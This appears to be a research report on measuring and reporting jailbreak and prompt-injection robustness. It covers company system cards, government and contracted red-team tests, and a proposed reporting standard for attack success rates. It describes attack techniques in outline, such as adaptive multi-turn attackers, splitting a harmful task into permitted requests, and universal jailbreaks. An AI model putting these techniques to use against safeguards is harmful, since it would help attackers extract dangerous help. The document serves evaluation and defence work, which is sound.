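OpenAI has adjusted its test sets to keep them difficult, which changes what the reported rates mean. For GPT-5.2, it used StrongREJECT requests but removed those that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. If every model passes the same 200 of 300 requests and one model fails ten of the other 100, that model's failure rate is 3.3% on the full set and 10% on the filtered one. Filtering makes differences between models easier to see, but readers can't compare a rate on the filtered set with one on the full set. OpenAI also traced some of one GPT-5.2 model's errors to the grader.

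OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on fixed jailbreak prompts from attacker models that it had instructed to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those earlier models did worse partly because the prompts were made to break them. The gap between their results and Astra's therefore exaggerates the improvement against jailbreaks in general.

Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This helps show whether Astra learned more than the style of the attacks it was trained on, but it doesn't make the comparison with older models fair.

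The multi-turn test is fairer in this respect, because its attackers respond to the model being tested. OpenAI counts a model as successful on n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This success rate is 100% minus the best-of-K attack success rate, so an 80% success rate over ten attempts means a best-of-10 attack success rate of 20%.

### Two results from the same outside tester

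Both cards include results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Its attacks on GPT-6 Astra had an estimated success rate of 8.5%. In a test of Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 requests, or 1%. These rates measure different things, so they don't show that Fable 5.1 is about eight times harder to break.

The 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 prompt injection attempts succeeds during coding, computer use and other tasks with tools. The 1% comes from 200 requests for information that the attacker made in chats. Half of these requests were dual-use, meaning they had both legitimate and harmful uses, and the two successes were in that half. A model could easily do well on one test and badly on the other.

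Even on the same tasks, the number of attempts would affect the reported rate. If all of Astra's scenarios were equally difficult and the attempts independent, a best-of-15 rate of 8.5% would correspond to 0.6% per attempt. If the model always failed in a few scenarios and never in the others, the per-attempt rate would also be 8.5%. For the same model, OpenAI reports a failure rate of 0.21% on its internal prompt-injection test, averaged over individual queries, which is about one-fortieth of 8.5%.

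Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, so these results are the best candidate for a direct comparison between the companies. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on the benchmark. Their figures are comparable only if both companies used the same edition of the attacks, the same number of attempts and equivalent filters. OpenAI's edition uses attacks from the first months of 2026.

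### Filters and the policy behind them

In Anthropic's test with hacking tasks, the attacker is a language model without safety training. It can call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times, learns when a filter has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. This test is much more demanding than a list of fixed prompts. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

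That result includes the filters, but Anthropic's overrefusal figures do not. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.34% on claude.ai, in tests Anthropic ran with its additional production safeguards off. A reader who combined the two results would credit the model with the filters' protection but overlook the harmless requests the filters block.

Anthropic accepts those blocked requests as a deliberate tradeoff. It sets a "safety margin" so that a request must look clearly safe to get past the filter, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The card does compare how often several models' filters block defensive coding work. Fable 5.1's filters block less of it than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's.

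The company's policy also determines what counts as a jailbreak. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's filters were designed to block. The same answer could therefore count as a successful jailbreak of Fable 5 but as permitted behavior from Fable 5.1, so the success rate would fall even if the two models behaved identically.

A test by Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, shows how much this definition can matter. The testers spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. They reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one of the 11 was a permitted repair of a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy also allows.

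Four of those ten sessions ended with a working attack, but only after a second, weaker model supplied the crucial steps. The testers therefore had no successes if we count only what Fable 5.1 did alone, and four if we count what a person achieved with both models. Anthropic expects weaker models would do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, but its account of the test doesn't include a control in which the weaker model attempts the same four tasks alone. That control would show how much Fable 5.1 contributed.

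### Google's documents

Google DeepMind puts full results in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is organized around severe risks, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, and does not include jailbreak resistance as a risk area. Its *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) announced a separate white paper on the security of Gemini 2.5, including against prompt injection. Someone looking for the settings of a Google test may therefore have to search three documents.

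AI companies have sometimes released models before publishing their documentation. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, apparently breaking commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit. After Google published the card, an AI governance expert called it "meager", and Fortune found Meta's card for Llama 4 similar in length and detail. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

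For newer Gemini models, testers also need to say how they accessed the model. According to *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, a guide by the software vendor Future AGI, Gemini 4 Argon came with real-time screening when Google opened it to developers in October 2026. A test through Google's developer service could therefore measure the screening and the model together.

### Government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for the government. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST reported that the DeepSeek models were far more susceptible to agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection that makes an AI agent take harmful actions.

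The gap was also large for public jailbreak prompts. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports compliance rates of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12% for the American ones.

According to TechRepublic, CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the companies' services. That can hardly be true of all seven models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4. If CAISI used hosted services for those three, their low rates may partly reflect filters that the DeepSeek models lacked. But the fourth American model, gpt-oss, has public weights. If CAISI ran it locally and its rate was also between 5 and 12%, a company's filters can't explain why it did better than the DeepSeek models.

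Public prompts are also a weak test of a well-defended model, because its developer may have trained it on them. CAISI itself concluded from experiments on agent hijacking that evaluations need to be adaptive. The 5 to 12% therefore reflects how the American models handle known jailbreaks and probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve.

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 before its launch, and the security company Penligent describes the findings reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In every round of testing, the institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, for hacking tasks. Some took only hours to develop. They kept working through long tasks and appeared not to reduce the model's performance.

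For a finding like this, which doesn't depend on a success rate, the important settings are the testers' skill, time and access, and the version of the model they jailbroke. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks reported before release, so those exact prompts may fail on the released model, but the institute expected further testing to find similar attacks.

"Within hours" can't be compared directly with the 74 hours in which Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1. The two teams may have differed in skill, tools and knowledge of the filters, and Trajectory Labs was working on a particular set of tasks.

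### DeepSeek R1 and other single numbers

In January 2025, researchers at Cisco reported that an automated attack on DeepSeek R1 had succeeded for all 50 HarmBench requests they tried. Many news outlets repeated the 100% figure. Even if the 50 requests were a random sample, the true success rate could be as low as about 93%.

CAISI's later results support the basic finding. R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 all complied with 95 to 100% of harmful requests when CAISI used public jailbreaks. Rates this close to the maximum can't show whether the later models had become somewhat harder to break. The 100% rate also didn't measure agent hijacking, which needed a separate test.

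Companies also publish single numbers. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new filter in Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". The number applies only to that technique, and its meaning depends on what counts as a case. A persistent attacker could still get past a filter that misses 1% of attempts.

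### Reasons for withholding details

The best reason for secrecy is that some details would help attackers. A working prompt is the clearest example, but a filter's exact threshold or a list of the tasks it failed on could also save an attacker time. The UK institute's findings show why a company might be cautious, because a universal jailbreak could be reused for many harmful tasks.

Publishing test prompts can also make a test less reliable, because developers can train on them, intentionally or by accident, and their models can then score well without becoming more robust. The fall in GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models after JailbreakBench released its prompts may be an example. OpenAI's tests with held-out attackers would have the same problem if its models were trained against those attackers.

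Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding details. A competitor could learn from the design of a filter that took money and research to build. But a company also has an interest in hiding unflattering results, and outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart.

These arguments justify withholding prompts and filter designs, but hardly apply to most of the blanks in the table of five tests. Knowing the number of requests, the temperature, the judge's name or the meaning of a margin would barely help an attacker. Companies can disclose such settings without releasing the prompts, as Anthropic already does with its attacker's 400-call limit and the kinds of task the attacker attempts.

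Companies could give auditors access to the details that do need protection, rather than publishing them. MLCommons does this with the evidence behind its jailbreak benchmark. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions of its models with and without harmlessness training, and uses their findings in its release decisions. An auditor with the full transcripts could check whether Anthropic was right to reclassify all 11 breaks that Trajectory Labs reported.

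Auditors could also settle disputes about which system produced an answer. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from that model and that the rest contained only general public information, SecurityWeek reported. Readers have to trust one side, but an auditor with access to Anthropic's records could check which model produced the outputs.

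The main objection to confidential audits is that the auditors may not be independent. Anthropic chose and paid its outside testers, and readers see their work mostly through Anthropic's summary. A government institute is more independent, but the public account of its GPT-5.6 tests still came from OpenAI's system card. Confidential audits also don't let other researchers repeat a test. They work better if the auditor can publish its own conclusions and the company publishes the settings that are harmless to disclose.

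## What should a robustness claim report?

Researchers have published several sets of recommendations for reporting jailbreak results. They agree that an attack success rate (ASR) alone is incomplete but disagree about what to add, largely because they have different claims in mind.

### Six proposals compared

| Proposal | Main requirements | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | A precise success criterion, population of requests and set of attack conditions; requests that are really harmful; the judge's error rates for each model and attack; a baseline of K plain requests | A list of software settings to record |
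| Beyer and colleagues | Documented templates, tokenization and number formats; equal budgets or equal success rates; several judges and a manual check; sampled answers; overrefusal | A baseline of repeated plain requests |
| Maple and colleagues, on attack variants | The ASR of every variant tested; the best and mean ASR; Union Coverage | The target model's settings; the judge's accuracy |
| Monteuuis and colleagues | The number of harmful verdicts required during the search and in the final evaluation; the judge's temperature; intervals | The attack's budget; the system prompt |
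| Nguyen and colleagues | A full record of requests, settings, attempts, baselines, verdicts and human labels | Adaptive attacks; overrefusal |
| Maple and colleagues, MLCommons benchmark | The same requests with and without an attack; a public grading standard; measured judge errors | Public details of the attacks and the judge |

Nguyen and colleagues give the most complete list for papers about attacks. They ask experimenters to save every prompt and answer in order, along with failed calls, retries and the scores that ended a search. Without these records, others often can't correct a flawed comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their case study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyze.

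The full list is also hard to follow. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat their complete experiment or collect formal human labels, and they don't claim that all the records they ask for exist. A standard that most papers could meet would have to prioritize some items on the list over others.

### What general standards miss

General reporting standards include some of the same details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Its checklist includes the number of test items, the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test, the grading model, a comparison with human graders, and the uncertainty of the result.

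STREAM would supply much of the information missing from the company system cards described in the previous section. But it covers capability benchmarks and treats red teaming as a different kind of test. Its summary checklist has no separate items for an attacker's budget, the number of attempts that count as one result, the temperature or the chat template. It asks for human performance as the baseline, whereas a jailbreak test needs the model's response to plain requests.

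Government guidance leaves a similar gap. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, published a best-practice document that explicitly excludes red teaming and tests of safeguards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments until March 2026 on a draft about automated benchmarks. Unlike in an ordinary benchmark, the test questions in a jailbreak search can change in response to the model's answers.

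NIST has also published a statistical method for measuring uncertainty, which it demonstrated on 22 models and three benchmarks of general ability. ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, describes another NIST draft that gives organizations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations. Evaluations tailored to each organization may be more useful to it, but their results will be harder to compare.

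Conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR have reproducibility guidelines for machine learning papers in general. Beyer and colleagues argue that guidelines should be tailored to each subfield, because researchers take general ones less seriously. A general question can also fail to reveal a missing setting, because an author who never thought about the judge's temperature could honestly answer yes when asked whether the paper reports all important settings.

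### The MLCommons method

MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, classified single-turn attacks by how they work, such as through role-play or encoding. Each attack belongs to exactly one category, so developers can report which categories their benchmark covers. MLCommons also recommends checking the judge on each family of attacks, because a judge that does well on average can still consistently misjudge one family.

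Version 1.0 of the benchmark, from October 2026, applies this classification. Maple and colleagues at MLCommons sent about 12,000 public requests to 12 models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely. They favored requests that most of the models had handled safely, and two people then chose 24 requests for each kind of harm. The results therefore describe requests that models usually refuse but sometimes answer, not harmful requests in general.

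The researchers sent each chosen request to eight models, both plain and under attack, with matching settings. The judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behavior as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation, so an answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it would still count.

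The main measure is the Resilience Gap, the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share under attack. It averaged 7.57 points but was negative for three models, which gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than on plain requests. Those models may have recognized the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have missed harm in unusual formats. The gap also does not show the overall level of risk. A model that goes from 1% to 9% unsafe answers has the same gap as one that goes from 40% to 48%, so readers need both rates.

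The judge's error rates, measured against human labels, do not apply to the benchmark's own answers. In that test, the judge missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers. At those rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of the benchmark's answers, even if all of them were safe. It actually flagged 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without an attack.

The labeled set had 859 answers to only 15 requests, and these answers must differ from the benchmark's in some way that affects the judge, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

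### Conflicts between the proposals

#### Temperature and random seeds

Monteuuis and colleagues consider the target's temperature and the attack's random seed secondary, while Nguyen and colleagues say papers should report both. Reporting these settings takes one line, so every paper should do it. Repeating the experiment with other temperatures or seeds takes much more computation, and only some claims need it.

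One temperature may be enough to show that PAIR beats Best-of-N by a wide margin on weakly protected models, but not that a model resists an attack. LAA's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 2% to 20% between temperatures 0 and 1. A claim about a method that searches for attack prompts also needs a second search seed, because another search would find different prompts, though a claim about a fixed set of prompts doesn't. Monteuuis and colleagues advise averaging over at least three seeds when the absolute rate matters.

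#### The best, average or combined rate

Maple and colleagues ask for the best, mean and combined success rates of an attack's variants. Which one should be the headline depends on the claim:

| Claim | Rate that supports it |
|---|---|
| An attacker who tunes the attack can break this model | The best variant, chosen on separate requests |
| The attack works without tuning | The default variant |
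| The attack doesn't depend much on its settings | The rates of all variants, with their mean |
| Few requests are exposed to this family of attacks | The combined rate, with the total number of attempts |

The best attack variant's reported success rate is too high if experimenters use the same requests to choose the variant and to measure its rate. For example, if nine variants each have a true success rate of 50% and their results are independent, the highest rate measured on 50 requests will average about 60%. Maple and colleagues at MLCommons avoid this bias by tuning attacks on separate requests, but they use only about 15, too few to distinguish variants of similar strength.

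#### One success or repeated success

The best-of-K rate suits an attacker who can recognize a useful answer and ignore the rest. The stricter rule that Monteuuis and colleagues propose suits someone who builds a prompt into an automated tool and needs it to work every time. If a paper reports how many of the K answers succeeded for each request, readers can calculate the success rate under either rule.

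The proposals for baselines agree that the baseline should get as many attempts as the attack. MLCommons compares single answers with and without an attack, while Chouldechova and colleagues want K plain requests as the baseline for a best-of-K attack.

### A standard in three levels

The amount of evidence a paper needs should depend on what it claims. Under a three-level standard, Level 1 would apply to every paper that publishes an attack success rate (ASR). Level 2 would add requirements for claims that one attack or model is stronger than another. Level 3 would add more for claims that a defense works. These claims would also have to meet Level 2 because they compare a model with and without the defense.

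The right-hand column gives an effect from earlier sections that each requirement would control or reveal.

| Level | What to report | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The estimand: success criterion, population of requests, attacker's access and counting rule, including K | Plain requests to Llama 2 succeeded 0% of the time with one answer and 50% with 100 |
| 1 | The test requests and how the experimenters chose them | Shared GCG suffixes averaged 26.7% on one list and 56.9% on another |
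| 1 | The attack's variant, budget, attacker model, stopping rule and seed | PAIR rose from 0.8% with one call to 54.4% with 100 |
| 1 | The target's version, test date, template, system prompt, sampling settings, number format, answer length and filters | Ordinary role prompts raised LAA's rate on Llama 2 from 2% to as much as 86% |
| 1 | The judge's version, instructions, threshold, temperature and number of verdicts | Translation attacks scored 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another |
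| 1 | The code for the attack and the scoring | Five rebuilt attacks averaged 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code |
| 1 | The result for each request | The same two totals can give a p-value of 0.04 or 0.15 |
| 1 | A 95% interval | A 50% rate on 50 requests is uncertain by about 14 points either way |
| 2 | The same requests and matched budgets | New budgets turned one attack's 32-point lead into a 50-point deficit |
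| 2 | Plain requests with as many attempts as the attack | Plain requests reached 83% with 50 attempts each |
| 2 | Two judges, at least one of which didn't guide the search | Two common judges differed by up to 25 points on particular attacks |
| 2 | About 100 answers checked by people for each attack or model, including rejected answers | o1's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 9 points to 2 |
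| 3 | An adaptive attack that works without the defense | JBShield's reported ASR rose from 0% to an average of 46.2% |
| 3 | The success rate at several budgets | Sampling 20 answers instead of one raised an attack on circuit breakers from 57% to 100% |
| 3 | Overrefusal, or ordinary tasks completed, at the same filter threshold | PIGuard cut the tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39% |

Many of these effects are among the largest measured, and most papers would see smaller ones. But readers can't tell how much a setting mattered in a particular test if the paper doesn't report it. Settings with small measured effects don't need their own line in the paper. For example, a looser token filter changed GCG's ASR by only one point, so recording the filter in the code is enough.

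The standard wouldn't apply to a paper that only shows that a weakness exists. Such a paper could simply leave out the ASR.

A claim can also state the budget required in Level 3 in terms of money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research organization, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one.

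McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they decided this in advance. These questions would be a useful addition to Level 3. Before testing a defense, its developers could state the ASR at which they would consider it broken.

### A completed form for "80% ASR"

Suppose a paper reports that a new attack "achieves 80% ASR" on an open model with 8 billion parameters. The form below completes the claim at Level 2. The entries are invented, and a real form would name the models and judges.

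| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The attack gets practical harmful help more often than repeating the plain request does |
| Counting rule | A request counts as broken if at least one of 20 answers succeeds |
| Requests | All 200 from the test part of a public list; none used for tuning |
| Attacker | Can send messages but can't see the weights or change the system prompt |
| Attack | 20 independent rewrites per request by an open model; no early stopping; one seed |
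| Target | Exact version; 16-bit weights; developer's template; no system prompt; temperature 0.7; top-p 0.95; no top-k limit; up to 1,024 tokens per answer; no filters |
| First judge | A public classifier, threshold 0.5, one verdict per answer, not used in the search |
| Attack result | 160 of 200 requests, or 80% (95% interval 74% to 85%) |
| Smaller budgets | 22% with one attempt, 51% with five |
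| Baseline of 20 plain requests | 104 of 200 requests, or 52% (45% to 59%) |
| Paired comparison | 66 requests broken only by the attack, 10 only by the baseline; difference 28 points (20 to 36) |
| Second judge | 64% for the attack, 37% for the baseline |
| Estimate from human labels | 61% for the attack (51% to 71%), 43% for the baseline (35% to 51%) |

The human estimates come from 100 answers in each test. For each sampled request, people read the answer that the first judge scored highest. In the attack test, they read answers for 60 of the 160 requests that the judge had counted as broken and for all 40 of the others. They found 45 harmful answers in the first group and two in the second, so the estimate is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 5% = 61%.

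In the baseline test, 48 of 60 accepted answers and one of 40 rejected answers were harmful. The estimate is therefore 0.52 × 80% + 0.48 × 2.5%, or about 43%. Both estimates could be slightly low, because a request may have had a harmful answer that the judge didn't score highest.

The paper could now replace "80% ASR" with a claim that readers can interpret:

"With 20 attempts per request, the attack obtained practical harmful help for about 61% of requests, compared with 43% when we repeated the plain request 20 times."

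The advantage is about 18 points, with a rough 95% interval from 7 to 29. A reader of the original claim could have credited the attack with all 80 points. The completed form shows that repetition alone achieved more than two thirds of the attack's success, and that the first judge overstated both rates. It also limits the claim to a model with no system prompt or filters, so a company that uses both would have to run its own test.

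This evidence wouldn't be enough for Level 3. If the model's developers had added a defense that cut the rate from 61% to 5%, they would still need to design an attack against it and measure how many harmless requests the defense blocked.

### What would the standard cost?

Level 1 mostly requires careful reporting, because experimenters already choose these settings and their experiments already produce a result for each request. Maple and colleagues likewise point out that researchers who tried several attack variants to find the best one already have the data to report the others.

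How much computation Level 2 adds depends on the attack. In the invented example, the baseline doubles the number of answers from the target model, from 4,000 to 8,000, but doesn't need the model that rewrites prompts. The baseline adds very little to a gradient search such as GCG. Each GCG step takes about as much computation as 90 answers, so a 250-step search takes as much as roughly 22,500 answers. Sending the plain request 250 times would add about 1%.

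In the example, a second judge would have to label 8,000 answers, but judging usually takes much less computation than running an attack. A person reading one answer per minute would need about three hours and 20 minutes to read 200 answers. With ten attacks, the reading would take more than 16 hours, so the manual check could take more staff time than any other step.

Level 3 takes the most work, mainly because someone has to study the defense and build an attack for it. Testing overrefusal takes little work, since each harmless request needs only one answer. The harmless part of CoCoNot would add 1,306 answers, less than a third as many as the example's attack test uses.

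#### What a small laboratory can leave out

A small laboratory can save money by making a narrower claim. It could test one model with one seed and a few attack variants, as long as it lists them and doesn't generalize to others. It could also use fewer requests when it expects a large effect. For example, testing two attacks on the same set of about 42 requests can be enough to detect a 20-point difference between them in a typical case.

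If a laboratory doesn't have the resources to run a strong adaptive attack, it can still publish a new defense and report which known attacks the defense stopped. It shouldn't call the defense robust, but it can release the code so that others can test it.

The laboratory should report the settings, the result for each request and the interval, which takes almost no extra work. Leaving out the plain-request baseline would save computation, but the laboratory could then claim only that a request succeeded within K attempts, not that the attack made it succeed.

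Beyer and colleagues propose small fixed subsets, which would also reduce the work needed for early experiments, but they warn that researchers and reviewers might come to accept results on a subset as sufficient. They also point out that saving work in one paper can create more work elsewhere. When every group picks its own 50 requests, later researchers have to rerun all the earlier attacks to compare them.

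### Releasing sensitive material in stages

Level 1 includes code and results for each request, which could help attackers if a paper released everything at once. Researchers can publish most of this material from the start, including the settings, the scoring code, and a table of each request's identifier and number of successes. Attack code and prompts that still work can wait until developers have had time to respond. Harmful answers and the most dangerous prompts may never be suitable to publish, but auditors could still inspect them.

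Waiting to publish doesn't help when the target is an open model, because its developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Maple and colleagues at MLCommons treat every release as irreversible and judge material by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They consider, among other things, whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials. A working prompt for weapons instructions is more dangerous if information is the main obstacle.

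They also decided to publish a model's results for a particular kind of harm only with a margin of error. Their current judge can't support such margins, so they withheld these results for all eight models. Withholding them is sensible for a public ranking of named products, where a wrong figure could mislead buyers or point attackers toward a model. Researchers comparing attacks would usually do better to publish an uncertain result and describe its uncertainty.

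McCaslin and colleagues propose a way to support claims that depend on secret details. The developer shares the details with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. For a jailbreak test, the statement could confirm that the prompts exist, that the judge's labels match the saved answers, and that the attack used the stated budget.

A secret judge is harder to reconcile with Level 1. MLCommons withholds the models and instructions its judge uses so that developers can't train their models to satisfy it. This is a reasonable precaution for a benchmark that will run again, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the benchmark's rates with those from other tests. Adding a second, public judge would allow that comparison while keeping the first secret.

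### Who would enforce it?

Beyer and colleagues want reviewers to reject papers that ignore good practice, and they want conference organizers to add the requirements to their reviewing guidelines. Level 1 lets reviewers check a paper quickly by trying to write down the formula for its headline ASR using only the paper. If they can't tell what K is, which answers the judge read or how many requests were in the test, the paper needs revision.

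Organizers could also require papers to include the results for each request in a standard file. Software could then recalculate the headline rate and its interval, and flag papers whose tables don't match their data. This would catch arithmetic errors, but not a wrong chat template or a biased judge. Reviewers would still need to examine the code and human labels for the most important claims.

If reviewers reject papers for wide intervals or missing records, authors have a reason to hide uncertainty or guess at settings they didn't save. Reviewers should accept "not recorded" as an answer and ask the authors to narrow the claim. They should be stricter when a missing item could reverse the main conclusion, such as when a paper ranks attacks without reporting whether their budgets were equal.

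Company system cards don't go through conference review, so others would have to apply the standard. Outside groups can score published documents against a checklist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did this by comparing three leading developers' reports with STREAM. Large customers have more leverage because they can ask for a completed form before they buy. A bank planning to build a customer service tool, for example, could ask for the attack success rate and the overrefusal rate under its own system prompt, with the same filters on in both tests.
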